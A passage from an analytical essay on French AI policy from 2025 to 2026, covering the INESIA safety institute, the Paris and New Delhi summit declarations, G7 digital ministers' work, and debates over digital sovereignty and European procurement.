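Arnaud Le Gall, a deputy from La France Insoumise, made the most sustained attack on this policy at the hearing. He argued that €109 billion with a small role for the state was not a strategy. Mistral AI was allied with Microsoft, and the Emirati fund behind the €50 billion campus was also a partner in Stargate. He asked Chappaz whether she had a guarantee that the fund's French and American projects would be kept separate, and how France would control the data in centres it did not own.

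Chappaz answered that these were private projects by international investors, and that France should look beyond who was funding them, because there would be no models without computing power. She pointed to Jean Zay, an existing public supercomputer for researchers, and Alice Recoque, a planned €300 million one that France and Europe were funding together. She defended the Microsoft partnership as good news and a way for a French company to reach customers, much as Ferrari had a year earlier.

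This is a decent argument for building data centres in France with foreign money if they would not be built otherwise. But Le Gall had asked about control, and she did not guarantee that the projects would be separate.

Chappaz also wanted an EU-wide equivalent of France's SecNumCloud label. ANSSI, the state cybersecurity agency, awards the label to cloud services that can protect the most sensitive data, including from foreign laws with extraterritorial reach. Under government policy, a third of the solutions the state used were to carry the label, and the most sensitive data was to stay on such services. Other governments had long resisted an EU-wide certificate, but she thought the geopolitical situation was changing their minds.

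Le Gall returned to the issue at the end of the hearing. Most French companies, he said, stored their data with Microsoft, where American law applied, so the Americans "don't need to attack us". He wanted the government to warn companies about this as openly as it warned them about Russia and China. Chappaz accepted that the government had communicated too little and said that the work on sovereign services was unfinished. The label would protect the companies Le Gall had in mind only if they moved their data to a certified provider.

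### INESIA

Chappaz opened INESIA on 31 January 2025. She said it would help people "to understand intelligence models to build trust", InDiplomacy reported. In *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), the dossier for the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, the government called the institute a first in Europe. It was at most a first for the EU, since Britain had launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley more than a year earlier.

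INESIA is a partnership of four existing public bodies. ANSSI brings expertise in cybersecurity, and Inria is the national research institute for computer science. LNE, the national testing laboratory, had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems for language, images and robotics. PEReN provides digital expertise to regulators. According to LNE (2025), the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, and the finance ministry's enterprise directorate lead the partnership. INESIA evaluates the reliability and performance of models, works on securing advanced models, and supports regulators. Through it, France joined the international network of AI safety institutes that the Seoul signatories had wanted.

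D'Intorni asked what resources INESIA would have, and whether it would be "a small observatory" unable to stand up to the information warfare of the great powers. Chappaz called the arrangement pragmatic, saying the government had pooled existing institutes' strengths instead of creating another structure that would add to the budget. She said the institutes could already evaluate the security and transparency of models and help private evaluators judge performance.

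Pooling helps because testing needs experienced people, who are hard to recruit, and LNE and Inria had them on the first day. But each of the four organisations has another main job, and severe risks from frontier models could easily come second to it. Chappaz gave no budget or staff numbers, which would have helped show whether that was likely.

Progress after that was slow. In September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme to evaluate the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). The sum was large for a research field, but small compared with the €360 million of public investment in AI training that Chappaz had described to the deputies. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) reports that the national institute published its first output on 7 December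 2026, more than 22 months after it opened. Boursorama presented the publication as part of a French effort to gain influence in AI safety while lagging far behind the United States and China in building models.

### What happened to safety

Ó hÉigeartaigh complained that the organisers of the Paris summit had "excised" risk rather than just deprioritising it. Participating organisations had to present emerging security threats and the companies' safety frameworks at events they had hastily organised in hotels around the city. The International AI Safety Report, the scientific review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, was discussed in a back room. In the opening address, delegates heard that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that the summit also paid little attention to present harms.

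He had expected more respect for the Bletchley process in Paris and was disappointed, but the declaration supports him. Only one of its six paragraphs deals mainly with trust and safety. In it, the signatories commend the earlier summits, "note" the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information. They mention neither biological weapons nor models that escape human oversight.

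American pressure may partly explain why the final text leaves out existential risk. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported that the United States had insisted that the text not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The final text mentions the United Nations several times and has a passage on energy and the environment, so France held out on those two points. It had less reason to resist on existential risk, because its own plan of November 2024 already left out the severe risks that ministers had described in Seoul.

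Chappaz answered that the summit had made *sécurité* central, even though it was not called a safety summit like its predecessors. The French version of the declaration uses that word to translate the "safety" of the Bletchley summit, but it is also the ordinary word for the security of computer networks. Her answer was reasonable in the second sense. ANSSI ran a crisis exercise on cyberattacks involving AI systems to coincide with the summit, and ANSSI (2025) later counted 57 press articles about the exercise. At the hearing, she spoke in detail about cyberattacks, manipulated training data and faked videos of politicians. But protecting AI systems from attackers is different from finding out whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

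Saint-Paul's question about terrorists and organised crime was the closest to the concerns of the Seoul summit. Chappaz replied that technology is neither good nor bad and that what matters is how people use it, but she added that France needed to build up its expertise with the other safety institutes.

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that a summit on acceleration, extreme risk and social harms at once would produce watered-down results on all of them. He did not want the next host to restore the Bletchley agenda, and thought that the countries and companies with the technical expertise should continue work on severe risks separately. This argument is less critical of the French than the rest of his commentary, since it implies that a broad summit was a poor place for such work. However, France did not hand that work on to another forum, which weakens the argument as a defence of Paris.

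Ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds ready for Paris, but the Paris declaration contains no thresholds or proposals for them and sets no new date. The failure was collective, and Britain and the United States were as responsible for it as France. But France controlled the agenda, and its own testing institute opened only ten days before the deadline. At the hearing in March, neither Chappaz nor the deputies mentioned the thresholds.

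## France at the New Delhi summit and later in 2026

France changed its digital minister again before the fourth summit. Clara Chappaz left the government in September 2025, and Anne Le Hénanff succeeded her in October as minister delegate for AI and digital affairs. In December, Chappaz became ambassador for digital affairs and AI, attached to the foreign ministry, according to Fondation France-Asie's *Interview Nouveaux Regards with Clara Chappaz* (2026).

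### Who went to India

President Macron paid an official visit to India from 17 to 19 February 2026 and spoke at the summit on the last day. Le Hénanff, Chappaz and the special envoy, Anne Bouverot, also attended, according to a press release from Business France, the state's export agency, published by Electronics Media as *A Landmark Week for France Highlighted by the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The French and Indian defence ministers were due to hold their annual dialogue, which was separate from the summit, during the visit, but the joint statement does not name the French minister.

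Le Hénanff's recorded role in New Delhi seems to have been small. Business France reported that she visited the French pavilion and emphasised "responsible AI governance and international cooperation". The wording is the agency's paraphrase and is too general to show how she weighed safety against innovation. She made her views much clearer later in the year.

Éléonore Caroit, the minister delegate for international partnerships, was to introduce a half-day event in Paris on 28 January, according to the programme published by the French development agency, AFD (2026). The event brought together France, India and African countries to prepare the summit's working group on economic growth and social good. It focused on how AI could help meet the United Nations' development goals.

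### Macron's case for independence

Macron argued France's case at length, telling the summit that "hegemony from any quarter is not a fatality," according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* (2026). He said India had chosen small language models, built for specific tasks and able to run on a smartphone, while Europe had invested in large ones such as Mistral AI's. He added that "both chose independence, and both were right."

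The two choices lead to different degrees of independence. A small model on a phone can work without a foreign data centre, but a large one needs a great deal of computing power, and foreign investors pay for much of that power in France. Macron welcomed cooperation with American models if it was based on "mutual respect and independence". He described the Emirati money in French data centres as "intelligent convergence" and denied that it created dependency. That description does not answer the question Arnaud Le Gall had put to Chappaz a year earlier about who would control those centres.

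On safety, Macron rejected the charge that Europe was "blindly focused on regulation" and called it a "safe space" for investment. His most specific proposal was a ban on social networks for children under 15, which he invited India to join. The next day, Bouverot also said "we must speak about safety. Especially for children", and called for stronger age checks and a fight against cyberbullying, according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026).

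This was a third meaning of the word, which had referred to catastrophic risks at Bletchley and which Chappaz had used mainly for cyberattacks. Protecting children is a good aim, but age checks do nothing about catastrophic risks or cyberattacks. In *India AI summit*, Kapoor (2026) described how a meeting on the safe use of AI had grown into an "all-purpose jamboree trade fair".

### What France and India agreed

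Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, raised their countries' relationship to a "Special Global Strategic Partnership" in a long joint statement (PMIndia, 2026). Most of the statement covers subjects other than AI, such as submarines and museums, but it includes a few AI projects at different stages of completion.

The most advanced project was a research centre for AI in healthcare, run by Sorbonne University, the Paris Brain Institute and the All India Institute of Medical Sciences (AIIMS) in New Delhi. Fondation France-Asie's interview with Chappaz confirms that it was inaugurated. Inria and India's Department of Science and Technology had signed a declaration of intent for a joint centre for digital sciences in India, which they also announced. Macron and Modi asked for the "early finalization" of a joint call for research projects in AI and applied mathematics, so researchers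 could not yet apply. The French side promised to bring the VivaTech fair to India. None of these items came with a budget.

Bouverot also described work outside the statement. France's Health Data Hub and an Indian partner, iSPIRT, had signed a memorandum on transferring health data across borders while protecting privacy, which she thought would be a world first. Current AI, the foundation launched in Paris, was working with the Indian translation platform Bhashini on an open hardware tool for India's many languages. France and India had also co-chaired the summit's working group on resilience, where they promoted energy-efficient AI.

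The rest of what the leaders said about AI is general. They wanted "secure and trustworthy AI" and affirmed the principles of openness and narrowing the global divide. They credited the summit with addressing "the risks" of AI but named none, and they made no plan to test models together.

France and India wanted cooperation in the "sectors of the future" to strengthen both countries' "sovereignty and decision-making autonomy". But the part of their statement on security and sovereignty covers fighter jets, space, critical minerals and cybersecurity, and never mentions AI. The AI research projects appear in the part on people, alongside student exchanges and visas. India was buying 26 French naval fighters, and the two countries planned to develop weapons together. Their AI projects involved sharing laboratories, which helps both countries do research but doesn't give either one a large model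 or the chips to run it.

### A delegation for "sovereign" AI

More than 110 French companies travelled to India with Business France. Twenty-nine of them, including Dassault Systèmes, Schneider Electric and the missile maker MBDA, shared a 436-square-metre pavilion, the largest international one at the summit. Relatively few developed general-purpose models. The delegation was mainly selling industrial uses of AI, along with energy, satellites and cybersecurity.

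Business France also advertised a "France Session" on how to scale "trusted, sovereign and high-performance AI". This was probably the 20 February panel that Digital Watch's *Scaling Trusted AI* (2026) covers, at which Estelle David of Business France listed the week's deals. The French company Exotrail would supply satellite propulsion systems to India's Dhruva Space, and the start-up H Company would work with St John's hospital in Bangalore.

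The panellists talked mainly about trust. Neelakantan Venkataraman of Tata Communications wanted companies to build it into every layer of an AI system, from the origin of its data to legal compliance. David Sadek of the defence company Thales described "friendly hacking", in which his team attacks its own algorithms to find their weaknesses. He said that trust needed proof, not just a label. These practices are useful for a company buying AI, but a system that passes all of Sadek's tests can still depend on a foreign supplier.

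It isn't obvious how two countries can be sovereign together. If France relies on an Indian system, India can withdraw it, just as an American company can withdraw a model. Chappaz gave the most plausible answer in her interview, describing "shared sovereignty" and saying that "together, we are less dependent on a handful of actors". On this view, the aim is to have several partners so that no single one can do much damage by leaving. Bouverot had expressed a similar idea in November 2025, telling DirectIndustry (2025) that France and India offered "a third way" by cooperating.

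More partners help only if they can supply what is scarce. India has engineers and a vast market, and France has research institutes and low-carbon electricity, but neither makes the most advanced AI chips. Fortune (2026) reported that during the summit India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains meant to counter China. India was spreading its dependence over several partners, as Chappaz recommended, but one of them was the United States, whose dominance the third way was supposed to reduce.

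### The New Delhi Declaration

The governments published their declaration on 21 February. It was signed by 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later. France, the United States, Britain and China all endorsed it, according to ThePrint's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* (2026). The list of signatories was much longer than in Paris, and it included the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign there.

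*AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reproduces the summit declaration in full. In its short passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories called both security and an understanding of "potential security aspects" important. They also recognised "industry-led voluntary measures" and the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of technical tools and benchmarks. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "safety" or "risk".

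Britain's complaint that the Paris text was too vague applies at least as well to the New Delhi text, so Britain probably signed more because the text contained nothing objectionable than because it was an improvement. For France, the larger number of signatories was a diplomatic gain, but the result was also a further step away from the work on risk thresholds it had agreed to in Seoul.

Developers of frontier models made separate promises. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, presented these as the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments on 19 February, just after Macron's speech, according to Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026). Chappaz claimed them as a joint achievement of France and India. She said thirteen leading developers would publish data on how people use their systems and test their models in underrepresented languages.

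Both promises could be valuable, and the second suits France, which since 2023 has wanted models that reflect its language. But neither concerns dangerous capabilities. Chappaz also described the result inconsistently, saying later in the interview that major platforms had committed to documenting their training data, which is a different and more demanding promise than publishing data on use.

### The G7 digital ministers in Paris

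France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the group's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May. Le Hénanff held the French portfolio, though the declaration published by the G7 (2026) names no minister. The declaration treats severe risks more seriously than the New Delhi text does. The ministers recognised that malicious actors might misuse AI for cyberattacks and for "the development of chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities", but they did not mention models that escape human oversight.

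The ministers responded cautiously. They wanted a "pro-innovation approach" to these risks and agreed to start discussions, with the OECD and members of the international network of public testing bodies, on making AI risk assessment frameworks easier to compare. This modestly resumes the work left unfinished at Seoul, which depends on comparable assessments. But the ministers set no date for a result and did not promise a common threshold.

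France got more of what it wanted on open models. The ministers endorsed a common vocabulary for AI openness, prepared with help from the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. They argued that confusion between degrees of openness undermined trust. A company that publishes only a model's weights gives users less than one that also publishes its data and code. Clearer terms would therefore help buyers, but they would not make a dangerous open model easier to recall.

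The other results, mostly tools, included a test of AI readiness for small companies, a French open-source detector that combines several methods of spotting AI-generated content, and common principles for protecting minors online. The ministers merely "noted" several pieces of French work on energy. The declaration does not mention sovereignty, the subject on which France and the United States were most likely to disagree.

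### When access became a problem

That disagreement became practical within weeks, when the US government restricted foreigners' use of models made by Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, in June. French ministers had warned since 2023 about depending on foreign AI, but usually because of concerns about market power or culture. The restriction showed that a foreign government could also cut off access to a tool.

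Le Hénanff responded on the radio on 15 June that "AI is not the Wild West". She argued that the suspension of Anthropic's models would allow Europe to "reduce its technological dependencies", according to RTL's *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West* (2026). She also said Europe had a framework for controlling AI and valued both innovation and protection.

The two halves of her answer address different problems. European law can set conditions for selling a model in Europe, but it can't make a company keep selling or overrule the American government. A suspension does not reduce dependence by itself. It gives Europeans a reason to build or buy alternatives, but those who relied on the suspended models have to manage without them in the meantime.

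In *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*, Imperatrice (2026) interviewed David Amiel, the minister for public accounts and government reform, about the government's plan for sovereign AI, which he linked to the Anthropic case. To protect sensitive data, the state barred its employees from using tools such as ChatGPT. It required them to use a French model instead. Several tools became available to all state employees from 16 June, sixteen months after the government promised each of them an AI tool.

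This is probably the clearest case of a French minister turning digital sovereignty into a rule. The rule protects the administration from a sudden loss of access and gives a French developer a large customer. But civil servants must use the French model even for tasks where an American one is better, and this disadvantage will grow if the gap between the models widens.

The G7's leaders met at Évian the same month. Macron had announced in New Delhi that protecting children from AI would be one of his priorities for the G7, but the leaders also had to discuss who could use American models. One idea was to give access to "trusted partners". France, as an ally, would have a good chance of qualifying, and its companies could keep using the best models. But the US government would decide who was trusted and could reverse its decision. Access on these terms would not meet even Marina Ferrari's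 modest definition of sovereignty, which was only that France and Europe make their own choices.

### Buying European

In the autumn the government concentrated on its own purchases. On 10 September Le Hénanff and Amiel signed a digital and AI pact with the software industry, including the lobby Numeum and Hexatrust, an association of cybersecurity and cloud companies. According to numerique.gouv.fr's *Pacte Numérique et IA*, the government promised closer dialogue with these companies to speed up the state's adoption of sovereign products, which is a weaker commitment than a promise to buy them.

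In *Mais à quoi donc sert un ministre chargé de l'IA*, Élodie Messéant (2026) questioned whether Le Hénanff's ministry had achieved much. According to Messéant, the minister had asked Mistral AI's chatbot what "we" had done for France, and it credited Le Hénanff with 600 AI "ambassadors" in 20 regions and an awareness campaign that reached 35,000 companies. These numbers measure outreach but do not show how many companies went on to use AI or whether they chose a French product.

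Le Hénanff defended her policy before the Senate's economic affairs committee on 4 November, in a hearing that Molierac (2026) also covered in *Souveraineté et emplois*. She presented a sustainable, inclusive and sovereign French "third way" and rejected dependence on American or Chinese models. To support it, she wanted a European preference, under which public buyers would favour European suppliers, according to Public Sénat's *Sécurité, emploi* (2026). Senators also pressed her on the environmental footprint of data centres and on cyberattacks.

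Bouverot had used the same phrase a year earlier for cooperation between countries like France and India. A European preference is narrower, because it would disadvantage Indian suppliers as well as American ones. France could do both by collaborating with India on research and buying from Europe, but it would then be sharing sovereignty mostly in science. Although her job as ambassador was to find partners abroad, Chappaz had also argued for public procurement from European companies.

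Foreign capital remained part of the plan. Chappaz welcomed the Japanese investor SoftBank's announcement of €75 billion for northern France and said that "every foreign investment helps strengthen a French actor". That is too optimistic as a general rule, since a foreign owner can rent a French data centre to a French company's competitors. She also cited a consortium of 28 French companies that had presented plans for an AI "gigafactory", a very large computing facility, worth more than €10 billion. This example fits the aim of independence better than SoftBank's investment does.

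The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, five days after the Senate hearing. Its title included the word "safety", which France had dropped in 2024 from the name of its own summit.
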